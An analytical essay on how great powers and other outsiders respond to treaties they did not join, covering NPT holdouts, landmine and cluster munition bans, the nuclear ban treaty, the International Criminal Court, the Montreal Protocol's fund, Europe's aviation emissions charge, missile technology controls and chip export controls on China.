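| Israel, NPT | Voted for the text but did not sign | Undeclared arsenal | Not joined | The United States stopped pressing in 1969 |
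| South Africa, NPT | Refused | Built six bombs and dismantled them | 23 | Peace in Angola and the end of apartheid |
| Argentina, NPT | Refused it as discriminatory | Mutual inspections with Brazil from 1991 | 27 | Civilian rule and better relations with Brazil |
| Brazil, NPT | Refused it as discriminatory | Mutual inspections with Argentina from 1991 | 30 | Civilian rule and better relations with Argentina |

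### Why some joined and others did not

Security explains the largest share of these cases. India, Pakistan and Israel had each recently fought an enemy, and they still face that threat. South Africa gave up its bombs soon after the war on its border ended. But security does not explain why Brazil waited seven years to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty after agreeing to mutual inspections with its only serious rival.

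Status helps to explain both that delay and India's position. A government can settle with a rival as an equal and still dislike signing a text that puts it in the lower of two classes. France cared about status as much as anyone, but the treaty put it in the upper class, so joining did not hurt its pride. The cut-off date put India in the lower class. Once India had tested, it could join only by giving up its weapons while facing China and Pakistan. This made it very hard for the parties to bring India in as a full member, if they ever wanted to.

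Changes of government mattered in South Africa, Argentina and Brazil but had little effect elsewhere. India was a democracy for almost the whole period, and Pakistan kept its nuclear programme under both military and civilian governments. France kept the same system of government from 1968 to 1992.

Outside pressure seems to have worked best on nuclear exports. It probably helped to end France's sale to Pakistan and to improve China's export rules. It did not stop China, India or Pakistan from building a bomb, or persuade any of the three remaining holdouts to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States also had other priorities in its relations with these countries. It eased its demands on Israel in 1969 and on India in 2005, and it gave Pakistan aid during the Soviet war in Afghanistan despite knowing about the country's weapons programme.

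These causes are hard to separate because five of the eight states joined between 1991 and 1998, when the end of the Cold War had made several of them safer at once and each accession left the remaining outsiders more isolated. Of the five, France and China kept their weapons, and the other three had already decided to do without them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine are better examples of states that gave up weapons as part of joining. They sent the Soviet warheads they had inherited to Russia and joined as non-nuclear states in the 1990s in return for money and security assurances. Russia later broke its assurances to Ukraine, so the next state to receive such an offer may want stronger guarantees.

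### The treaty's defenders and critics

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, and about 190 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, says the treaty was central to preventing proliferation but finds much weaker progress on disarmament. The treaty's role in preventing proliferation is hard to prove because many members had no interest in a bomb, and American guarantees and threats restrained allies such as South Korea and Taiwan. Still, inspections and a legal promise probably made it easier for neighbours to trust one another.

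Critics say the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept their side of the bargain. Some of the non-nuclear parties were frustrated enough to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons outright in 2017. So some countries that accepted the earlier treaty decades ago now call it discriminatory, as China and India did from outside it.

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty. Their latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. It was the first time three conferences in a row had failed, according to Elbahtimy (2026) in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*. The immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran. American delegates insisted on wording that faulted Iran, diplomats told Arms Control Today (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran rejected the wording and objected to the removal of an earlier passage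 condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Israel, which had not joined the treaty, had helped to bomb sites that the treaty's inspectors monitored in a member state.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for resisting serious disarmament talks. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, calls the conference a monument to nuclear complacency. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, is more sympathetic to the treaty and says rhetorical support for it remains strong but follow-through has been weak. The conference's failure did not change any state's legal duties, because the parties had extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. That extension also removed the non-nuclear states' best chance to make their continued restraint depend on disarmament by the five nuclear powers.

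## What do great powers do when others write a treaty without them?

The leading nuclear powers wrote the treaties of the 1960s themselves. Since the 1990s, smaller and middle powers have completed several treaties that great powers opposed or stayed away from. The United States followed many of the rules on landmines and some of those on cluster munitions for years without joining either treaty. It treated two other treaties as threats. It tried to keep its allies out of the ban on nuclear weapons, and it imposed sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court. Russia and China have mostly ignored these treaties, although Russia retaliated against the court after its judges ordered the arrest of Vladimir Putin.

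### Landmines

Anti-personnel mines explode when a person steps on or touches them, even decades after a war has ended. In 1996, governments at UN talks that required consensus agreed only to limit how armies use them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months and sign a complete ban. At the final negotiations in Oslo, the Clinton administration asked for an exception for Korea, another for mines that protect anti-tank mines, and a nine-year delay. The other delegations refused. The Mine Ban Treaty opened for signature in December 1997, and the United States, Russia and China did not sign.

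American policy has changed direction several times since then:

| Year | President | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton | Plans to join by 2006 if the Pentagon finds alternatives |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | Drops the plan to join, but will give up mines that do not disarm themselves |
| 2014 | Obama | Stops buying mines and rules out their use outside Korea |
| 2020 | Trump | Allows use anywhere |
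| 2022 | Biden | Restores the 2014 limits |
| 2024 | Biden | Sends mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump | Lifts the limits again |

American conduct changed less than these announcements suggest. Congress stopped exports in 1992, and production ended in 1997. American forces laid many mines in the 1991 Gulf War but, apart from one reported case in Afghanistan, none in the next three decades. The clearest break came in November 2024, when the United States shipped mines to Ukraine. FCNL, a Quaker lobby group in Washington, says the shipment went against both the export ban and Biden's own 2022 policy. Ukraine, a party to the treaty, broke its rules by accepting the mines. According to Amnesty International USA, a Pentagon memo of 2 December 2025 lifted the American prohibition on using them.

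China has given up less. It stopped exporting mines in the 1990s, and in 2005 it began voting for the yearly General Assembly resolution that urges states to join the treaty. Russia announced limits on exports in 1994 but laid mines in Chechnya, and has used them widely in Ukraine since 2022. More than 50 countries once made mines. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), produced by researchers from the campaign for the ban, lists China and Russia among 12 states outside the treaty that develop, produce or acquire them.

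Russia's invasion of Ukraine led some members to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew in December 2025, and Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave in early 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members, and that all five governments cited the invasion. According to FCNL, officials in Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making mines again. Ukraine could not leave because the treaty does not let a state at war complete its withdrawal until the war ends. Its government says it can "suspend" some of its duties during the fighting, but UN Peacekeeping reports that Landmine Monitor's researchers dispute this.

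Russia had not campaigned for any of these exits. It was heavily armed, outside the treaty and still using the weapon, which was enough to make its neighbours want the weapon back. But Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay in the treaty.

### Cluster munitions

The United States, Russia and China have neither signed nor joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter dozens or hundreds of small explosives over a wide area. Many of these explosives fail to go off until somebody disturbs them later. Norway led talks on the ban after consensus negotiations had stalled, and delegates adopted the convention in Dublin in May 2008. It has 112 parties and another 12 signatories, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026).

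A few weeks after the Dublin conference, the Pentagon promised that from the end of 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. Congress set the same standard for exports. The last American manufacturer stopped production in 2016. But in 2017 Trump's Pentagon dropped the deadline because it had no adequate replacement, and Biden later bypassed the export standard for Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025) counts at least seven American transfers between July 2023 and October 2024.

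The United States has since moved further away from the ban. Mines Action Canada reports that it gave an Israeli manufacturer a three-year contract for cluster munitions, although Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known producer had stopped making them. The group also reports evidence that the United States intends to make the weapons itself again. There are also allegations that Israel, the United States or both used cluster munitions in Iran in 2026. One of the campaign's researchers told The National that they could not verify these allegations (*Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions*, 2026).

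Russia has used both old stocks and newly developed models in Ukraine. China does not appear among the recent users, but Human Rights Watch lists it as one of nine countries, including Russia, India and Israel, with new evidence of production in 2026.

Lithuania left this convention too, in March 2025, and at least 47 countries condemned the decision. The other members have kept the central rule against using cluster munitions. Ten countries used them in the convention's first 15 years, and none was a party, according to UN News' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* (2025).

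### Whether the bans changed outsiders' conduct

The political scientist Adam Bower argues that a treaty can change the behaviour of great powers that reject it. His article on landmines, *Norms without the great powers*, explains this through social pressure. Governments care how others see them, and once most states treat a weapon as unacceptable, an outsider has to justify using it. Bower finds widespread changes in conduct among members and among outsiders with large armed forces, such as the United States. His later book compares the mine ban with the International Criminal Court. *Norms Without the Great Powers*, a review of the book in E-International Relations, reports his finding that several outsiders have partly adapted to the mine ban and support an eventual complete ban. He also concedes that some try to escape it by promoting other legal texts with narrower rules.

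The American record supports this argument. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the mine ban in 1997, and American forces could have used mines in Afghanistan and Iraq but almost never did. Even when Biden sent mines to Ukraine, officials defended the decision in terms that reflected the ban. They gave assurances that nobody would have needed to give in 1980, saying that the mines stopped working when their batteries ran down and that Ukraine had promised not to lay them where its civilians lived.

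One objection is that outsiders gave up only what they needed least. The United States had aircraft and precision weapons that did much of what mines do, and it kept an exception for Korea, the one place where its generals thought mines were essential. It dropped its limits when Ukraine needed help against Russian infantry. Russia, which fights large ground wars on its own borders, gave up almost nothing. The treaty also can't have caused some of the restraint, because Congress restricted mine exports five years before the Ottawa signing. The campaign against mines was already under way by then, so it may have produced both the American law and the treaty.

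The record on cluster munition production supports the objection more than it supports Bower's argument. UN News reports that 18 countries have stopped making them and that all of those except Argentina have joined the convention, while the 17 countries that still made them or reserved the right to do so were all outside it. Countries that were ready to stop seem usually to have joined as well. There are therefore few examples of countries that stopped permanently without joining, though these figures don't capture temporary restraint, such as the years when American factories made none.

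The five withdrawals from the mine ban complicate both views. Finland and Poland were legally bound by the ban and had followed it for years, but they still left once they expected to need mines. A strong military need can therefore override both a treaty commitment and an outsider's informal restraint. Social pressure probably had the most effect where the weapon was useful but not vital, as mines were for the United States for about 25 years. Civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq benefited from American restraint even though it did not last.

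### The ban on nuclear weapons

Campaigners then tried the same approach with nuclear weapons, hoping to outlaw them first and bring in the countries that had them later. In October 2016 a General Assembly committee voted to open negotiations, with 123 states in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain and France were among the 38 that voted against, while China abstained, according to Exchange Monitor. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks. On 7 July 2017 the remaining delegations adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1. Its parties may not make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, host another state's weapons, or help anyone do what the treaty forbids.

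The United States, Britain and France rejected the nuclear ban treaty the day it was adopted. In a joint statement quoted in UN News' *UN conference adopts treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2017), they said that they "do not intend to sign, ratify or ever become party to it". They called the treaty incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years, and said that their legal obligations would not change. Elayne Whyte Gómez, the Costa Rican diplomat who chaired the talks, replied that it had once been unimaginable for all five recognised nuclear powers to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But France and China kept their arsenals when they joined that treaty, and the ban would require both countries to give them up.

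In October 2018, China and Russia joined the United States, Britain and France in issuing the *P5 Joint Statement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, which the British government published. The five governments said the treaty banning nuclear weapons would not eliminate "a single weapon" and could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also denied that the ban contributed to customary law, which puts their objection on record in case a customary rule ever forms.

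In a paper of 17 October 2016, before the negotiations opened, American officials asked NATO governments to vote against talks on a nuclear weapons ban, "not to merely abstain", and to stay away if the talks went ahead, according to ICAN's *US pressured NATO states to vote no to a ban* (2016). ICAN, the campaign behind the treaty, points out that the Americans called a ban without the nuclear powers meaningless even though they also warned that it would have serious military effects.

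The second claim is more convincing, because the United States defends its allies partly with nuclear weapons and needs their help to do so. InDepthNews reports that the paper said at least nine of the provisions under discussion would directly affect American commitments in NATO, Asia and the Pacific. The Carnegie Endowment explained in 2017 that a ban could add to pressure on European countries to send home the American nuclear bombs on their territory, or not to replace the aircraft that carry them. A ban could also reopen old arguments within NATO and make it harder for the alliance to face Russia together.

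Every NATO member voted as the United States asked except the Netherlands, which abstained. The Netherlands was also the only NATO member to join the negotiations on the nuclear weapons ban treaty, partly because of a motion in its parliament, according to Chatham House. It then cast the only vote against the finished text, which it considered unverifiable and incompatible with its NATO obligations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted*.

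Sweden, which was not yet in NATO, voted for the treaty. Within weeks, the US defence secretary, Jim Mattis, reportedly warned Sweden's defence minister that signing could endanger cooperation between the two countries' arms industries and affect Sweden's relationship with NATO (Defense News' *Mattis reportedly threatens Swedish defense cooperation over nuclear treaty* (2017)). The Swedish government was already divided. According to RUSI's *Sweden’s Choice*, the foreign minister thought Sweden could sign and still meet its defence commitments, while the defence minister was reportedly against signing. The government decided not to sign in 2019, after an official inquiry had advised against it, so it is unclear whether the American warning was decisive.

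In October 2020, when the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons was three ratifications short of the 50 it needed, the United States wrote to states that had ratified it. The letter said that they had made "a strategic error" and should withdraw, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2020). None did, and the fiftieth ratification came within days. American pressure seems to have influenced mainly governments that relied on the United States for their defence.

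The nuclear weapons ban treaty now has 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026. The nine nuclear-armed states, the NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan did not attend, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). Germany, Norway and Australia had sent observers to the parties' first meeting in 2022, so some American allies have since moved further from the treaty.

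On 4 December the parties adopted a declaration that calls nuclear deterrence a "fallacy" and asks every outside state to join, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports. No nuclear-armed state has given up any weapons because of the treaty, and none has adopted part of it while staying outside, as the United States did with landmines.

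### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and, in some cases, aggression. The United States voted against its statute in 1998. President Clinton signed the statute in December 2000, hoping to influence the court's rules, but the Bush administration announced in May 2002 that it would not ratify it.

American officials object most to Article 12 of the Rome Statute, which lets the International Criminal Court try a citizen of an outside state for a crime committed on a member's territory. They say this binds the United States to a treaty it never accepted. The court's supporters answer that the statute places no duty on the American government. A country can already try foreigners for crimes committed on its soil, and supporters argue that it may hand that power to an international court. The dispute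 matters in practice because American troops serve in many member states.

Congress responded with the American Service-Members' Protection Act, which Bush signed in August 2002. The law restricted American cooperation with the court and allowed the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans, and some allied personnel, held by the court. Critics called it the "Hague Invasion Act". The law also cut off military aid to countries that had joined the court unless they promised not to hand Americans over to it. NATO members and several other close allies were exempt, and the president could waive the cut for others.

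The promises were bilateral non-surrender agreements. Article 98 of the statute bars the court from asking a state to surrender someone if doing so would break certain existing agreements, and American diplomats used this clause to keep Americans from being surrendered to the court. More than 100 governments signed. Many lawyers thought the drafters had meant the clause only for narrower agreements, such as those covering troops stationed abroad.

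In July 2003 the United States suspended military aid to 35 countries that had not signed agreements to keep Americans out of the International Criminal Court's hands. Some, including Brazil and South Africa, still refused to sign. American commanders complained that they were losing contact with Latin American armies, and in 2006 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice compared the cuts to "shooting ourselves in the foot". Congress removed the last restrictions on military aid in 2008.

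By then the Bush administration had also found the court useful. It had described the killings in Darfur, Sudan, as genocide, but Sudan was not a member, so the court could act only if the UN Security Council referred the case. American officials first proposed a separate African tribunal. In March 2005 they abstained, letting the referral pass, after the Council added a clause exempting citizens of other non-member states serving in Sudan. China abstained too. Under Obama, the United States voted to refer Libya in 2011 and helped to transfer two African suspects to The Hague. Biden ordered officials to share evidence of Russian crimes in Ukraine in 2023. Russia is not a member either, so the United States was supporting the same kind of jurisdiction that it rejects for its own soldiers.

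The Trump administration first imposed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court in 2020, after the court's judges had allowed an investigation in Afghanistan that covered alleged torture by American forces and the CIA. The sanctions froze any American assets of the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and one of her senior colleagues. Biden lifted them in 2021. Later that year, Bensouda's successor, Karim Khan, set aside the American part of the investigation, saying that he had limited resources and that the Taliban and Islamic State had committed worse crimes. Critics suspected he was giving way to pressure.

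In November 2024 judges at the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant over the war in Gaza. Trump authorised new sanctions in February 2025. By the end of that year the warrants were still in force, and the sanctions covered eight judges and three prosecutors. Some of these officials reported losing bank cards and online accounts that depended on American companies.

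### When a great power attacks a treaty

A great power loses little by refusing to join a treaty or voting against it. The United States, for example, voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI, even though the panel cannot bind anybody. A great power opposes a treaty more strongly when it tries to keep other states from joining, or punishes members and officials. One plausible explanation is that great powers do this when a treaty could put their own people on trial or weaken their alliances.

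| Treaty | Outside power | What the treaty could do to it | Its response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine ban | United States | Limit allies' help with mines | Complied in part, then reversed |
| Mine ban | Russia, China | Very little | Russia ignored it, and China ended exports |
| Cluster munitions | United States | Little, since allies may still fight beside it | Complied in part, then reversed |
| Nuclear ban | United States | Stop allies from hosting or supporting its weapons | Pressed states to stay out or leave |
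| Nuclear ban | Russia, China | Little | Objected in a joint statement |
| Criminal court | United States | Try Americans and Israelis | Aid cuts and sanctions, but help with other cases |
| Criminal court | Russia | Try its president | Criminal charges against court officials |
| Criminal court | China | No case against its officials so far | Stayed outside without a campaign |

Russia and China are the best comparison on the International Criminal Court, because neither is a member and both have reasons to dislike it. Russia signed the court's statute in 2000 but did little about the court until 2016, when the prosecutor described Crimea as occupied and Russia withdrew its signature. After the judges ordered Putin's arrest in March 2023, Russian authorities opened criminal cases against the prosecutor and several judges. China has faced no such warrant. In 2020 the prosecutor declined to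 open an investigation into the treatment of Uyghurs, mainly because the alleged crimes took place inside China, and the Chinese government has largely left the court alone.

The two weapons bans that the United States did not attack also support the explanation. During the cluster munitions talks, American officials pressed their allies to protect joint operations. The final text lets members fight alongside outside states that use the weapons, as long as the members do not use them or expressly request their use. The nuclear ban has no similar exception. If its drafters had allowed allies to keep planning and training with American nuclear forces, the United States would have had less reason to fight the ban, but the ban would also have been much weaker.

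Some cases fit less well. The Philippines and Thailand, both American allies, joined the nuclear ban, and the United States still gained access to more Philippine bases in 2023. Kazakhstan, a military ally of Russia, ratified the ban in 2019 without visible punishment from Moscow. None of the three hosts nuclear weapons, so perhaps a great power reacts only when a treaty would disrupt something it does with an ally. Israel also fits the term "ally" only loosely, since it has no mutual defence treaty with the United States.

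The explanation also fits the timing poorly. Since 2003, the court has had the power to try Americans for crimes in Afghanistan, and its first prosecutor, Luis Moreno Ocampo, disclosed in 2007 that his office was examining the country. Obama imposed no sanctions, even after Bensouda reported in 2016 that American forces appeared to have tortured prisoners. Biden objected strongly to the warrants against the Israeli leaders but opposed a sanctions bill in Congress. Trump imposed sanctions in both of his terms. The danger to Americans and Israelis gave every president a reason to oppose the court, but they disagreed about how far to go.

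## Do trade penalties, payments and technology denial change an outsider's position?

China and India have both faced trade penalties, offers of money and refusals to sell them technology. They joined the ozone treaty after its members added a fund for developing countries to their ban on trade with non-members. In 2012, when Europe tried to charge airlines for their emissions and offered no money in return, China and India helped defeat the charge. When other countries withheld rocket technology from India and AI chips from China, each lost time and put more effort into making its own.

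### The ozone treaty's trade ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. They also destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, developed countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Developing countries that used little of them per head got ten more years.

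CFCs do the same damage wherever they escape, so factories moving to outside states would have undone the treaty's cuts. The negotiators therefore restricted trade with outsiders. *Article 4*, published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, introduced the restrictions in stages. From January 1990, parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from outside states. They then had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban those imports. They also had to consider banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, which would have covered many electronics. An outside state could escape the import bans by proving that it kept the treaty's rules, so the bans penalized breaking the rules more than failing to join.

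South Korea is the clearest case of a country giving way to the threat of trade penalties. According to a 1997 study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, it could probably have made all the CFCs it needed, and it expected adapting to cost far more than other countries would pay. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the Montreal Protocol put its American and European markets at risk. It joined in 1992. A year later the parties decided not to ban goods made with CFCs, because detecting the traces would have cost more than it was worth, so the threat to South Korea's electronics was never carried out.

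### What India and China wanted

India and China stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first because they thought rich countries had caused ozone depletion and should pay to solve it. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 per cent of its CFCs, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010). India and China were just beginning to make refrigerators for a mass market. One estimate at the time was that they would use a third of the world's CFCs by 2008, so the treaty could not succeed without them.

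India had further objections. Western companies owned the patents on the substitutes, and Indian officials feared depending on chemicals India could not make. Critics at home called this "green imperialism". Two-thirds of India's CFC users were small or informal businesses, which the government did not know how to find, let alone convert. China was easier to persuade. Its refrigerator makers wanted to keep exporting, its scientists had pressed the government to act, and its weak environment agency stood to gain staff and authority from running foreign-funded projects.

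The parties met in London in June 1990 to tighten the treaty. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the United States had opposed a fund to avoid setting a precedent for other environmental problems, but changed its position shortly before the meeting, after Margaret Thatcher and others urged President Bush to do so. In UNEP's *Decision II/8*, the parties agreed to pay developing countries "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of obeying the treaty. If the fund's members could not reach consensus, a decision needed majorities among both developed and developing countries. Developing countries had asked for technology transfers on "preferential and non-commercial terms" and were promised "fair and most favourable conditions".

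The parties set the fund at $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with another $80 million to cover India and China. They raised the total to $200 million in June 1991, at a meeting that welcomed China's decision to join, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. In December 1992 a British minister described a fund of $240 million, according to Hansard (1992). The parties therefore seem to have budgeted about $40 million for each country. Individual donors also budgeted for new members. Britain offered $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990).

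At the end of the London meeting, India's delegate said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries but that the new one met many of their concerns. China acceded in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

### Penalty, payment or cheaper substitutes

The timing suggests that money mattered most to China and India. Neither had joined when the London meeting opened, although the import ban had been in force for nearly six months. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, explains that the ban alone was too weak because countries that only used CFCs had to join to be sure of their supply, but China and India made their own. By 1989 China had 12 CFC factories and India had four. They could have created a separate market by supplying other outsiders, weakening the ban for everyone.

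The penalty still had some influence. In London the parties also agreed to ban CFC exports to outsiders from January 1993, and India joined about six months before then. Pfluger thinks India's officials remained reluctant and ratified because they wanted the aid and feared the sanctions. China also wanted its companies to be able to trade with countries that had joined.

Cheap substitutes came too late to explain much of what the two governments decided in 1990. DuPont and others had announced competitively priced alternatives for some uses in 1988, but many substitutes sold for five to ten times the price of CFCs. The fund was meant to cover that difference. Falling costs, along with an American tax that rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995, do more to explain why most rich countries stopped using CFCs ahead of schedule. But the big chemical companies had made clear by 1990 that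 they would abandon CFCs, which made staying with the old technology look less attractive.

The OECD concludes that nobody can measure how much each cause contributed, partly because the causes strengthened one another. Each country that joined left outsiders with fewer places to sell, so when the fund brought in India and China, it also made the trade penalty harsher. By 1997 only 24 states, with about 120 million people in total, remained outside.

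Joining did not quickly change what China and India did. China's use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994 and India's nearly tripled, which the treaty allowed. In 1996 China asked the fund to pay for converting one plant that made halons, the related chemicals in fire extinguishers, while it was building others. The fund's committee refused such requests and would not pay for plants built after August 1995. India complained that it had received just over $10 million by 1995 after expecting about $2 billion, according to *The phase continues* in the Indian magazine Down To Earth. Both countries ended nearly all CFC production before the 2010 deadline, although scientists later traced a rise in emissions of one CFC after 2012 largely to illegal production in eastern China.

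### Europe's charge on foreign airlines

From 1 January 2012, the European Union required every airline using its airports to hold permits for the carbon dioxide its flights emitted. The rule covered the whole journey, so a flight from Beijing to Paris needed permits for emissions over China and Russia too. Airlines got most permits free. The EU expected fares to rise by 2 to 12 euros per passenger, and China put the cost to its airlines at 95 million euros a year, according to RNZ's *EU ETS banned by China* (2012). Other governments had no treaty to join, but the EU could exempt incoming flights from a country that adopted equivalent measures.

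The scheme's cost was small for an industry as large as aviation, and most of the opposition was about who had the right to set the rule. In *China Russia Joint Statement on EU ETS* (2011), the two governments opposed "any unilateral, mandatory actions without mutual agreement" and wanted the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, to handle the subject. That December the European Court of Justice upheld the scheme. The ruling settled the question in European law but did not persuade opponents outside Europe.

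On 6 February 2012 China's aviation authority barred the country's airlines from paying the charge, or raising fares because of it, without government permission, according to China Daily's *China bans airlines into EU carbon scheme* (2012). The airlines could no longer obey both China and the EU, so to enforce the charge the EU would have had to fine them or ban them from its airports. Airbus, the European aircraft maker, said soon afterwards that China was holding up orders worth billions of dollars.

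Two weeks after China's order, governments opposed to the scheme met in Moscow and called on the EU to stop applying it to foreign airlines. They discussed countermeasures, including a formal complaint to ICAO and a ban on taking part in the scheme. Indian officials had already raised the possibility of charging European airlines to fly over India or cutting the number of their flights (Arab News' *China bans airlines from joining EU emissions scheme* (2012)). DW's *ETS under fire* (2012) counts 26 governments at the Moscow meeting, but the text reproduced in AACO's *Joint declaration of the Moscow meeting on inclusion of international civil aviation* (2012) names 23, including the United States, China, India, Japan and Russia. The higher figure is probably the number that objected to the scheme.

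The US Congress was slower. In September 2012 the Senate passed a bill that let the transportation secretary forbid American airlines to take part if that was in the public interest. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Disappointing, short-sighted Senate bill could jeopardize international action on aviation pollution* stressed that the bill itself banned nothing. On 9 November ICAO began high-level talks on a global scheme, and three days later the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents. The House of Representatives passed the bill the next day anyway, and the Fund's *U.S. House passes superfluous bill to stop airlines from complying* (2012) criticised the vote. President Obama signed the bill on 27 November. The law therefore cannot have caused the suspension, though the Senate vote may have contributed to it.

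The EU has kept the charge for flights within Europe, including those of foreign airlines. In 2016 ICAO adopted a global scheme under which airlines buy credits to offset some of the growth in their emissions. The scheme is much weaker than the European rule. Participation is voluntary until 2027, and China, India and Russia stayed out of the voluntary stage. The Environmental Defense Fund thought the European law was the only pressure that had made ICAO act. If so, pressure on outsiders produced an agreement, but a weak one written in a forum where the outsiders had a say.

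Europe was in a much weaker position than the ozone treaty's parties, which already accounted for more than 90 per cent of the production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals when the London meeting opened. In 2012 the EU was acting alone against most of the world's other large aviation markets, and it had aircraft to sell to them. It also offered the objectors no money.

### Missiles and rocket engines

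In 1987 the G7 governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to limit exports of missiles and missile technology. Its members normally refuse to sell anyone a complete missile or rocket that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The MTCR is not a treaty, and each member decides on its own exports. But a 1990 American law added penalties for foreign companies that traded in the restricted technology, even if their governments had never accepted the rules.

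The United States used that law against China after Chinese companies helped Pakistan acquire M-11 missiles. It imposed sanctions in 1991, lifted them in 1992 after China promised to observe the MTCR's guidelines, and imposed them again in 1993 over further transfers to Pakistan. In October 1994 China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles that could reach the MTCR's limits, and the United States lifted the sanctions again. In 2000 China promised not to help other countries build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and in 2002 it published export rules with a control list close to the MTCR's.

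China had a strong reason to promise limits on its missile exports, because the sanctions blocked American technology and threatened its business launching American-built satellites. But it made these promises one at a time, usually when it could get sanctions lifted in return. The 1994 promise covered complete missiles but left room to argue about components and know-how, and American officials went on accusing Chinese companies of selling missile parts. China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 2004, but the members decide by consensus and have not admitted it. Sanctions probably helped end China's sales of complete missiles, but they did not stop the help to Pakistan that had prompted them.

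In 1991 India's space agency agreed to buy liquid-hydrogen rocket engines from Russia, along with the knowledge to make them, so that India could launch heavy satellites. The United States said the deal broke the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and imposed sanctions on both countries' space agencies in 1992. The next year Russia, which wanted American space contracts, agreed to withhold the technology. It sold India seven finished engines instead.

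India started its own engine project in 1994. The first flight with an Indian-made engine of this type failed in 2010, and the first success came in January 2014. The denial therefore caused a long delay, though India might also have taken years to master the Russian designs.

The MTCR slowed India's civilian launcher but did little to hold back its missiles. Liquid hydrogen has to stay below about −250°C, so an army cannot easily keep a missile full of it ready to fire. India's military rockets mostly used solid fuel. India first tested its Agni missile in 1989, and by 2012 it had tested a version with a range of about 5,000 kilometres.

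India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in June 2016 and kept all its missiles. It had promised the United States in 2005 to follow the MTCR guidelines, as part of the same rapprochement that led the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt it. Italy held up India's entry for several months, apparently because of an unrelated dispute over two Italian marines. By then the members had little left to withhold, and they gained more from India's cooperation on exports than from keeping it out. India also gained from joining. It makes the BrahMos cruise missile with Russia, an MTCR member, and the partners had kept the missile's range just under 300 kilometres but began to extend it after India joined.

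### Chip controls and Chinese AI

In October 2022 the United States stopped sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines for making them. The next year, the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of more of their own chipmaking equipment. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international group for controls on civilian technology with military uses, was poorly suited to agreeing on such rules because it works by consensus and Russia is a member. Wasil and colleagues report that others have accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists.

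American officials did not offer to lift the chip controls if China accepted a rule in return. Shortly before the controls, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The controls should therefore be judged by how much they delayed China, and we cannot learn from them whether China would have joined an agreement to get the chips back.

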